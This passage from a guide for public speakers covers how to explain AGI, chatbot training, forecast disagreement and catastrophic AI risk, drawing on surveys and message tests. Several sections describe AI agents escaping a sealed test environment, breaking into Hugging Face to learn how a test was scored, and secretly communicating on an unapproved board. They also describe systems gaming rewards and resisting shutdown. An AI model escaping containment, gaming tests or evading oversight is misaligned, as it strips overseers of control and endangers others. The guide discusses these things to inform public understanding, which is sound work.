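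Across the experiment, about 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Part of that gap is probably because the polling company wouldn't let the researchers put the link next to the question, so people saw it only on the last screen. The researchers also couldn't match signatures to statements, so nobody knows whether any statement increased actual signing. Of the people who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one.

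The effects on policy views didn't last. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in how many wanted politicians to intervene. A speaker who wants the audience to act should therefore ask them to do so during the talk.

The balanced statement, which is the most like a fair-minded public talk, slightly reduced willingness to sign. The overall drop came mainly from people who had no clear opinion beforehand. Someone who has just learned that the effects on jobs are uncertain may have good reason not to sign yet. A talk with this result may have worked if the speaker wanted people to understand the uncertainty, but it would disappoint an organizer who wanted signatures.

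### Making a catastrophe plausible

None of these studies explains how to get from a concern people already have to one they find far-fetched. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the US research firm Engagious, offers a suggestion, though the evidence is weak. Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which parts of a script they like.

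The first script based its case for worrying about catastrophe on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with a real incident from July, in which OpenAI's agents escaped the company's closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a sizable persuasive effect and that talk of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like scaremongering.

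The firm recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and data centers, then moving to the Hugging Face incident, possible catastrophes, and finally specific laws. This order would partly satisfy both camps, since the talk starts where Trippenbach and colleagues would start and still covers the danger that MIRI wants people to hear about.

Engagious doesn't name the client who paid for the research or say how many people took part. Focus groups are usually small, and a client that wants stronger safety laws would welcome this conclusion. The firm also made other changes between rounds. It dropped an argument that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanizing, and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped, and there was no comparison group. The finding is best treated as a reason to try showing people events that have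 already happened before asking them to imagine future ones.

A speaker who uses the incident also has to tell it accurately. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. That is worrying, but it isn't a story about machines that wanted to hurt people. Participants in the second round brought up *Terminator* and other films, perhaps because the script had acknowledged the likeness to Hollywood and science fiction. An audience that knows these films may assume the agents wanted to hurt people if the speaker leaves out their apparent motive.

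In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, including mandatory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This makes the choice of opening less important than it seems, because a speaker who wants support for measures like these may not need to convince the audience about extinction first.

### Choosing by aim

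If the aim is understanding, message tests are almost irrelevant, because none of them measured understanding. The speaker should lead with whatever the audience most needs explained, and a short poll before the talk is a better way to find that out than a national ranking of messages.

A speaker who wants listeners to take catastrophic risk seriously has to discuss it. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines alone shifted opinion a little. It probably helps to begin with a documented incident, then explain how a much more capable system could do greater damage. Listeners' concern should match the evidence, so a speaker who leaves them certain that everyone will die has misinformed them.

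To prompt action, a speaker should start with a harm that someone in the audience could help prevent, and name the person who will decide. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum contrasts a February 2026 protest in London against extinction risk, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against one data center in Pennsylvania, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Marching takes more effort than signing, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But unlike the marchers, the petitioners had a single decision to influence. Policymakers, by contrast, can act on a national or global problem. According to the same post, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used catastrophic risk to persuade over a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures.

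Speakers should say at some point what worries them most, whichever risk they lead with. In the library, a speaker could start with the audience's interests without hiding their own concern by saying near the beginning, "My biggest worry is that people will lose control of AI, and I'll explain why later. Most of you asked about electricity and water, so I'll start there."

Some campaigns leave out their main concern. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that videos backed by AI safety groups don't always discuss the direst forecasts, and that some focus on how fast AI is improving or on systems that behaved unexpectedly. Such videos can be accurate and useful. But if a speaker is motivated by the risk of extinction and talks only about jobs, listeners can't judge the argument that persuaded the speaker, and they may support a retraining program that does nothing about that risk. If they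 later learn the speaker's motive, they have reason to wonder what else the speaker left out. No experiment has measured how much this reduces trust.

Extinction's last place in the tests is also a weak reason to leave it out. The scores are relative, so they don't show that hearing about extinction put anyone off. Someone in the audience will probably ask anyway whether AI will kill us, and a speaker who has avoided the subject will then have to introduce it, explain it and say why they left it out, all in a short answer.

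## Explaining artificial general intelligence

An audience needs to know what kind of AI the speaker means before it can judge whether people might lose control of AI. In five minutes, or about 650 words, a speaker can define AGI, describe how today's systems work and what they get wrong, and say when experts expect more capable ones. The hard part is that many listeners already have a picture of AGI, perhaps from a film, and will fit what they hear into it.

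### One system, four verdicts

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most "economically valuable work". This standard is demanding because a system has to work largely on its own and do better than people, not just match them.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposed a scale that rates AI systems by how well they do most non-physical tasks compared with people. An "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median adult with the relevant skill, and the levels above it are "Expert", "Exceptional" and "Superhuman". The researchers thought "Competent" came closest to most earlier definitions of AGI.

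In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult across ten abilities, including reasoning, mathematics and memory. They measure these abilities with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people, and give each ability equal weight. An AI that scores 100% counts as AGI.

At the other extreme, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived, because chatbots could handle a wide range of subjects and tasks. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, therefore counts as AGI under one definition but falls well short under others.

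| Definition | What AGI requires | GPT-4 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | A wide range of subjects and tasks | AGI |
| Morris and colleagues | "Competent" level or higher | "Emerging", one level short |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten abilities | 27% |
| OpenAI's charter | Autonomy, and better results than people at most valuable work | Not AGI; Morris and colleagues match this standard to "Exceptional", three levels above "Emerging" |

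GPT-5 scored 57% on the Hendrycks test in 2025, with nothing at all for storing new long-term memories.

It also matters which people a system is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer proposal from Google DeepMind, would use a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system that drafts contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers would do well by that standard but badly when compared with skilled adults.

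These differences became news in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither had named a definition or a test. One result Brockman promoted was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI agent must work out the aim of unfamiliar puzzles without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between steps. The organization that runs the test said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more broadly that a system's performance is only as general as the tasks in the test, and that whoever claims AGI often chooses those tasks.

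OpenAI's leaders don't agree on how much the term "AGI" matters. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman had called it an "irrelevant marketing term". A speaker can still use the term if they define it, but shouldn't let a talk turn into an argument about whether AGI is here. If someone asks, a good reply is "It is by some definitions, but not by others. Which job are you wondering about?"

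Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* helps explain the word "general" by comparing a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but can do only one kind of thing, with the first large language models, which could do many kinds of things badly. AGI would have to do many kinds of things well.

### Consciousness, malice and robots

None of the four definitions of AGI requires consciousness, but people can easily come to believe that AGI means a conscious machine. Chatbots write "I think" and "I'm sorry", and the only general intelligence people knew before was their own. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether a machine has a soul. Morris and colleagues note that scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine, so the speaker shouldn't promise that AI isn't conscious.

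> "AGI is about what a system can do, whether or not it feels anything. Scientists don't agree on how to test a machine for feelings, but we can test whether it can do a bookkeeper's job."

Other listeners don't realize that an AI system can do damage without malice, while pursuing a goal that people gave it, as OpenAI's agents seem to have done when they broke into Hugging Face. They naturally ask "Why would it want to hurt us?" because stories about dangerous machines usually have a villain and people are used to judging one another by their intentions. Human malice still matters, because a criminal can misuse a system that has no bad intentions of its own.

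> "People who dam a river for electricity can harm the fish without hating them. A very capable AI could do harm in a similar way, by pursuing a goal without regard for other things we care about."

Most definitions of AGI cover only non-physical tasks, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed a set of tests that includes cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the "economically valuable work" in some definitions could include plumbing. Morris and colleagues say physical skill would make a system more general but isn't necessary. Picturing AGI as a robot is attractive because people can see a robot and perhaps switch it off.

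> "AGI could run in a data center and work through the internet, writing software or paying invoices. It could do a lot of work, and a lot of damage, without a robot body, though having one would let it do more."

### How a chatbot produces an answer

Language models work by prediction, but only 24% of the people Battiston and colleagues surveyed knew this. People reasonably expect a chatbot to look things up or follow rules, because search engines and ordinary software do. They are partly right about looking things up, since many chatbots can now search the web, but the model that writes the reply doesn't contain a list of answers.

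In the first stage of training, a computer takes a passage of real text, hides what comes next and has the model predict it. The computer then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the right continuation more probable. It repeats this across an enormous amount of text. When someone later types "The capital of Australia is", the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text. It might calculate 95% for "Canberra" and 3% for "Sydney" (these figures are invented). The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The same process can therefore produce a right answer or a wrong one.

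> "A chatbot builds its answer piece by piece, using patterns it learned from huge amounts of text. Programmers wrote the learning process, but no one writes the answers in advance."

Predicting the next word well can require solving new problems. Someone who has understood the explanation so far may still object that a system that "only predicts the next word" can't do this, because the description is correct and the predictive text on a phone is so limited. But a model that has to predict what follows "37 × 48 =" could have memorized 1,776, and there are far too many possible multiplication problems to memorize, so a method for multiplying gives better predictions. Agüera y Arcas argues more broadly that predicting language well demands considerable knowledge of the world. Developers also train models further on solving problems, so prediction isn't the whole of their training.

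The strongest evidence comes from mathematics, where a system can't copy a proof that nobody has written. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026), a mathematician's account of where the field might go, describes "the start of a massive explosion of mathematical outputs".

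> "A system has to do more than copy to predict the answer to a problem nobody has solved. AI has now helped prove theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for more than a century."

A speaker should also say which system did what, because listeners who hear that "AI" solved a famous problem may credit the chatbot on their phone. For example, an internal OpenAI model produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for moving fluids, and the company then used GPT-6 Astra to verify it. As AGI Society notes, an achievement spread across several systems isn't evidence that any one of them can do all of it.

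### Fluent answers and reliable answers

A chatbot can give a wrong answer in the same confident prose as a right one. It is natural to trust a chatbot that writes well, because people who explain something smoothly often know what they are talking about.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 simple questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants. The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, the same five models succeeded on an average of 86% of the groups.

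Some drop is inevitable, because small error rates add up. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time:

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

The best models did better than this because many of their errors fell on the same few questions.

People working without a calculator or internet access got 91% of the original questions right, so the best models were more accurate on a single try than the average person. Nobody tested whether people would be as consistent across repeated tries. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the scores don't measure how often models make mistakes in everyday use. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters less to someone who only types.

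Most wrong answers also came without a warning. An AI judge found that OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative on 7% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and Anthropic's on 39%. The researchers didn't count how often correct answers expressed doubt, so an answer that expresses doubt may be no more likely to be wrong than one that doesn't.

Reliability matters more when a task has many steps. AI agents now often, but not always, finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports that GPT-6 Astra could work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at an 80% rate.

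> "A chatbot can sound just as sure when it's wrong as when it's right. The best ones are right most of the time, so the mistakes are easy to miss, and it's worth checking anything that matters."

### What metaphors do to an audience

Speakers often describe AI as an assistant, a tool or even a colleague. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such descriptions matter. In November 2024, the researchers assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were each under five minutes long and shared an introduction, a conclusion and an account of how language models learn from data. They differed in whether they presented the models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far language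 models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as forming intentions or feeling tired.

The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other groups combined. Ratings rose by about half a point for thinking and emotion, but not for bodily states such as tiredness. Ratings for emotion still reached only 2.15, so most viewers thought that language models have little or no emotional life. The machine and tool videos didn't lower ratings below those of people who saw no video. A speaker who calls AI a machine can therefore avoid encouraging people to believe it has a mind, but probably won't dissuade those who already believe it does.

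The tool metaphor may also have had a drawback. People who watched the tool video trusted the models' answers more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31), but the experiment did not show that the extra trust was deserved. Watching any video also made people more confident in their ratings of mental capacities, which warns speakers that a talk can make an audience more certain without making it more accurate.

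In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people, and the companion video had the same effect. This time participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented chatbot. Some of its replies contradicted themselves, for example stating that people can dive at a sunken city and then that diving there is banned. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on contradictory replies. Of the three metaphors, "machine" therefore has the best evidence for a speaker who wants a careful audience.

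The experiments compared whole videos, so they can't show whether single words such as "thinks" or "wants" matter. They also measured beliefs within minutes of viewing, and none of the questions covered AI risk. It still seems sensible to describe what a system does when that takes no more words. For example, "it gave the wrong date" is as short as "it lied about the date" and doesn't imply an intention. When human-like words are hard to avoid, such as in saying that an AI agent "pursues a goal," a speaker can add that they describe the agent's behavior and not its feelings.

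### Presenting timelines when informed people differ

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI would speed up its own development. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

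Later that month, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, meaning he thinks it is as likely to come before 2040 as after. He also gave about a 20% chance that AI will become more competent than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, put that chance above 50%. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the AI researcher Paul Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year.

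"2030 or 2040" would be a poor summary of this disagreement, because matching the best experts and automating all work are different events. An AI system might be able to do a job years before employers, regulators and customers let it. A speaker should name the event as well as the date. Speakers shouldn't average the forecasts, because the guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample of experts and none of them predicted 2035.

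It is more useful to explain why people disagree about how quickly AI will progress. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so developers can train a system on millions of attempts and reward the correct ones. It is much harder to check automatically whether a manager handled a dispute well. People who expect rapid progress think that AI research is enough like mathematics for AI to take it over, and that other fields will follow. Skeptics can point to what models still lack. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that weak learning abilities hold today's models back, and calls it "totally wrong" to think that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

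Audiences can check near-term predictions themselves and see which are more accurate. For example, Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, an online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

A speaker should also give the date of each forecast. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, about two years after ChatGPT came out, Erdil defended a forecast that full automation of remote work was roughly 30 years away. His estimate has since become shorter too, although the two forecasts may not cover exactly the same work. Quoting the old figure as his current view would mislead the audience.

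### A model explanation

The following explanation takes a little over two minutes to say, which leaves time for the audience to think about the question in the middle.

> "Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most desk work about as well as people can. Desk work includes writing reports, fixing software, planning budgets, and answering difficult emails. AGI could run in a data center without a robot body, and it might not feel anything. There's no agreed test for it, so when a company says it has built AGI, it's worth asking what its system can do."

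The definition starts with work that listeners know. The third sentence addresses robots and consciousness without discussing films, and "might not" leaves open whether machines can have feelings.

> "To train today's chatbots, engineers first have a computer work through a huge amount of text, predicting what comes next and adjusting billions of numbers to improve its predictions. Nobody types in the answers. The engineers then train the system further on problems and tasks, such as writing a program that has to run."

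This explanation presents the system as a machine, the approach that did best in the experiments on metaphors. Its last sentence answers the objection that the system only predicts the next word.

> "AI's results are uneven. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven since 1859. But AI models have also miscounted the coffee mugs in a picture. On one set of simple questions, the best models were right about 97 times out of 100. Would that be good enough for one part of your own job?"

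Listeners may trust AI too much if they hear only about the proof, or dismiss it if they hear only about the mugs. Whether 97% is good enough depends on the task, since it is plenty for suggesting dinner recipes but far too low for calculating drug doses. If someone asks about consistency, the speaker can add the 86% figure, which takes longer to explain.

> "Informed people disagree about when AI will be able to do nearly everything we do. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier this year he thought that was much further off. The researcher Ege Erdil's middle estimate for automating all work is 2040, but he thinks there's a one-in-five chance that AI will outdo every human expert before 2029. I don't know who's right."

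Each forecast comes with the forecaster's name and the event predicted, so speakers can replace it when the forecaster's view changes. Speakers with their own forecast can give it after the range and say what would change their mind.

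## Explaining catastrophic risk and how uncertain it is

A speaker has to explain how more capable AI could cause a disaster, and then how sure anyone can be that it will. A listener who expects AI to match the best human experts by 2030 may still see no danger in it, because calculators surpassed people at arithmetic decades ago without threatening anyone.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

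People use "AI risk" for disasters with different causes. In *misuse*, AI makes it easier for someone to do deliberate harm, for example by helping a terrorist group engineer a virus. In an *accident*, nobody intends harm, but a system fails or its operators are careless. People can still switch the system off and repair the damage. In *loss of control*, an AI system keeps acting in ways that people don't want and can no longer stop.

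Loss of control is the hardest of these to picture without borrowing from films. In an essay reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described it more usefully as AI agents earning money, buying their own computing power and spreading across networks, beyond human control.

A speaker should say which kind of disaster they mean, because a remedy for one can be useless against another. Checking who uses a powerful model makes misuse harder, but does nothing about a system that goes wrong inside its developer's data center. The kinds also overlap, since a criminal could deliberately release an agent that nobody can stop.

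### The argument for loss of control

The risk of AI misuse needs little explaining, because people already know that some would use a terrible weapon if they had one. The risk of losing control of AI has to be argued for, usually in four steps. Listeners can accept some steps and reject others, so a speaker should present each one with the best reason to doubt it.

The argument starts from the claims that AI systems are becoming more capable and that people are letting them do more on their own. The first claim is now hard to dispute, so the better objection is to the second. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", argue that organizations adopt new tools slowly and that people decide at each stage how much authority to hand over. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) concludes that most AI researchers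 see AI in much the same way. But a company that fears losing to a competitor may hand over authority sooner than it thinks wise.

The second step is that developers train a system's goals into it rather than writing them. They reward results that score well, and the system learns to do whatever earned the reward. A company that rewards an AI agent for closing customer complaints may get one that closes them without solving anything. The AI researcher Stuart Russell summarizes the problem as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that 54% of researchers surveyed in 2023 called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. At the Harvard event, Kestin raised the objection that language models learn from human writing and so may grasp what people mean. They often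 do, but a system can know what people want without acting on it.

Training can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Developers can watch what a system does, but they can't yet reliably tell why it does it. In the 2023 survey, 61% of researchers thought it unlikely that users would be able to know the true reasons for a typical AI system's choices by 2028. A skeptic can answer that we test bridges and medicines by their results, and that weaker systems will reveal most faults while they are still easy to fix. That is a good answer as long as a system behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, but a system that can recognize a test might not.

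Finally, a capable system may resist correction, even without a survival instinct. An agent can't finish a task once someone switches it off, so staying on is useful for almost any goal, as are money and computing power. Many researchers have doubts about this. When Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that some advanced AI systems would have each of 11 traits in 2043, the median researcher rated only one, taking actions to gain power, below an even chance. Even if these things would be useful, a system may never seek them. Developers can also train it to accept being shut down, although that training could go wrong like any other.

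A system that resisted would still have to succeed against people trying to stop it. Suppose one listener gives each of the four steps, and this last condition, an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are, and another listener gives each 50%.

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

The two listeners differ moderately at each step but end up with estimates of 33% and 3%, which helps explain how informed people can be so far apart. The method is better for finding out where people disagree than for producing an estimate. A speaker can put the steps on a slide and ask, "Which of these do you doubt most?" The method produces poor estimates because splitting a story into more steps tends to make it seem less likely, and because these steps describe only one route to disaster.

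### What the Hugging Face break-in shows

The July break-in gives a speaker a real case for part of this argument. It doesn't need technical detail:

> "In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' computer security skills in what should have been a sealed-off system. Hundreds of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Investigators think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored."

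METR's investigators also found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board. Axios reported that the incident led OpenAI to pause parts of its work on its most advanced models.

The case supports the first two steps well, because the agents acted on their own over many steps and sought information about the scoring in a way their developers didn't want. It partly supports the third, because the safeguards failed to keep the agents isolated. It is weak evidence for the fourth, because the motive METR found most likely was unrelated to avoiding shutdown. The break-in was an accident in which OpenAI temporarily lost control of some agents, which is far short of the permanent loss of control that people mean by existential risk.

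These agents were taking a security test, so they had more reason to try breaking into computers than an assistant that books train tickets. One incident also can't show how often agents behave this way. The 700 agents were probably copies of one model or a few, though an audience may imagine 700 individuals each deciding to join an attack. With copies, the danger is that a single flaw can appear hundreds of times, which is different from the danger of a conspiracy.

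### Where 5% and 16% come from

Audiences who have followed the argument will want a number, and the one they have most likely heard is the 2023 survey's median of 5%. The mean of the same answers was 16.2%. Both figures can truthfully be called the average, so campaigners can quote the higher one and skeptics the lower.

Nine invented answers show how this happens:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30%, 80%

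The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the total of the answers (144) divided by nine, or 16%. If the person who said 80% had said 20%, the mean would have fallen to about 9% and the median would still be 5%. A few high answers pull up the mean because nobody can balance them by answering below zero.

The median can also mislead. At least half of the real respondents answered 5% or less, but 47% answered 10% or more, so hardly anyone was in between. Saying "researchers think the risk is 5%" therefore treats two groups of nearly equal size as one.

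Grace and colleagues also tested how much the wording affected the answers. They asked each researcher one of the first three questions below, chosen at random, and asked everyone the fourth.

| What the question asked about | Median | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 10% | 51% |
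| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" results of very advanced AI, such as extinction | 5% | 38% |

The median in the second row is twice as high as in the first, even though losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all the ways together. This is partly because researchers tend to answer in round numbers. Once slightly more than half choose 10% or above, the median jumps from 5% to 10%. That share rose by only four percentage points, which could be chance.

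The fourth question had a clearer effect. Researchers had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for the worst outcome was 9%, well below 16.2%. Having to leave room for good outcomes probably lowered their answers. The conditions people are told to assume can also affect their answers. Kestin and Soares told their Harvard audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the Harvard results aren't directly comparable with the researchers' answers.

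Some researchers object to surveys that ask AI researchers how likely catastrophe is. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading scientific society for AI, declined to take part because he thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that expertise in AI isn't expertise in forecasting. They cite a 2022 tournament in which 88 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the tournament's AI experts.

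All these answers are now dated. The researchers gave theirs in October 2023, before AI agents could do a day's skilled work. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, held another round in 2024, and its *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon". But Kauk was still using the 2023 answers as a benchmark in November 2026.

In mid-2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% who named malicious use and 8.8% who named misinformation. This is compatible with the 5% estimate, because a researcher can believe extinction is that likely and still worry more about crimes that are already happening. The response rate was below 8%, so the sample may not represent the field.

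*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may have changed a lot, but the questions differ too much to measure the change.

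### How to state a probability

Words alone convey the size of a risk poorly. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. One listener may take "meaningful" to mean 1% and another 40%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found a similar problem in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Readers in 24 countries took climate scientists' phrases, such as "very likely", to be less extreme than the scientists intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the text gave a number alongside the phrase.

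For medical risks, psychologists often recommend *natural frequencies*, which are counts of cases, such as "10 out of every 1,000 women". Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave people problems such as working out what a positive test result means. Correct answers rose from 16% when the problems used percentages to 46% when they used counts. Extinction doesn't fit this format, because there is only one world, so there are no cases to count. "In five worlds out of a hundred, everyone dies" is vivid but may suggest that someone has observed the hundred worlds. A speaker can count researchers instead, as in "Out of every 100 who answered, 47 put the chance at 10% or more."

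Speakers can probably admit uncertainty without losing much trust if they express it as a numerical range. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) report five experiments with 5,780 people. Giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal warning that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. The experiments used facts such as unemployment figures, with much narrower ranges than the AI researchers' 0% to 70%. A range that wide could make an audience think that nobody knows anything, so the speaker should explain why it is wide, and can use the steps of the argument to do so.

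A survey range conveys uncertainty about the risk better than a list of famous people's estimates. These people are well known partly because their views are strong, so a list can't show how common each view is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes a list of estimates of the probability of "doom", which run from under 0.01% for the AI scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It also points out that some people mean extinction by "doom" and others mean permanent disempowerment.

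A spoken version needs the source, its date and the outcome:

> "In one 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will wipe us out or permanently take away our power over our future. About half of those who answered put it at 5% or less, and nearly half put it at 10% or more. The question didn't specify a time frame. AI has changed a lot since then, and nobody can check yet who's right."

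Speakers who have their own estimate can add it here, along with the step of the argument on which it depends most.

### How listeners respond to arguments

Explaining the counterarguments to AI risk may leave an audience less worried. In 2024, AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in four rounds. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave their estimate again. In the first round, where counterarguments followed each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. In the main round, 500 people saw arguments without counterarguments, and 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

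The comparison is rough because the rounds used different people and the first had only 40. Counterarguments also don't always lower estimates, since the Harvard event included them and estimates still rose. A speaker who wants the audience to understand the risk hasn't failed if their estimates fall.

One of the eleven arguments, that AI might contribute substantially to making music, was a decoy. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. This is a good reason to distrust feedback forms about whether a talk was convincing. People also gave lower estimates when they chose from ranges on buttons, and changed their answers more when they used a slider. With roughly 45 people per argument, the ranking of the other arguments may be mostly noise, but those about human behavior getting out of hand did better than those about AI as a rival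 species.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. Participants were apparently told that experts put the risk at about 5%, but the participants' own median estimate was 11%, so many would have had reason to lower their estimates. Quoting the 5% figure could therefore reassure an audience that the speaker meant to alarm.

Longer one-sided material seems to have a larger effect. In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, Georgiadis (2023) showed 500 people news articles or videos about the danger. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. The study had no comparison group, and participants may have guessed what the researcher hoped to find. It measured concern, so it can't show whether anyone understood the argument better.

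### Why some people rejected the 2023 statement

In a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk and 26% disagreed. The group then put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. It sorted the reasons given by the 31% who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share | A possible reply |
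|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Ask which ones, and treat it as a judgment about priorities |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% | Ask which step of the argument fails |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% | Discuss how long it would take to prepare |
| People will stay in control | 9% | Explain that developers train goals and don't write them |
| AI has benefits | 9% | Agree, and say that the risks could be large as well |
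| AI isn't capable of it | 5% | Describe what recent systems have done |

The most common reason for disagreeing with the statement was that other dangers were more serious. The statement prompted this comparison by naming pandemics and nuclear war, which many people considered more serious than AI. Climate change also came up often. Younger people were more likely to give this reason (43%, against 28% of older people). People who gave it might still support safety rules for AI. Speakers can avoid this argument, which has little to do with AI, by not ranking AI against other dangers.

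Only about 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction, and two people objected that AI has no body. A speaker who mainly prepares answers about robots is preparing for an objection that few objectors raised. But people can't always identify the real reasons for their opinions, and some who flatly said that AI won't cause extinction may have thought the idea sounded like science fiction. The survey also predates the AI agents of 2026, so fewer people may now say that AI isn't a threat yet.

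### Whether to say that experts agree

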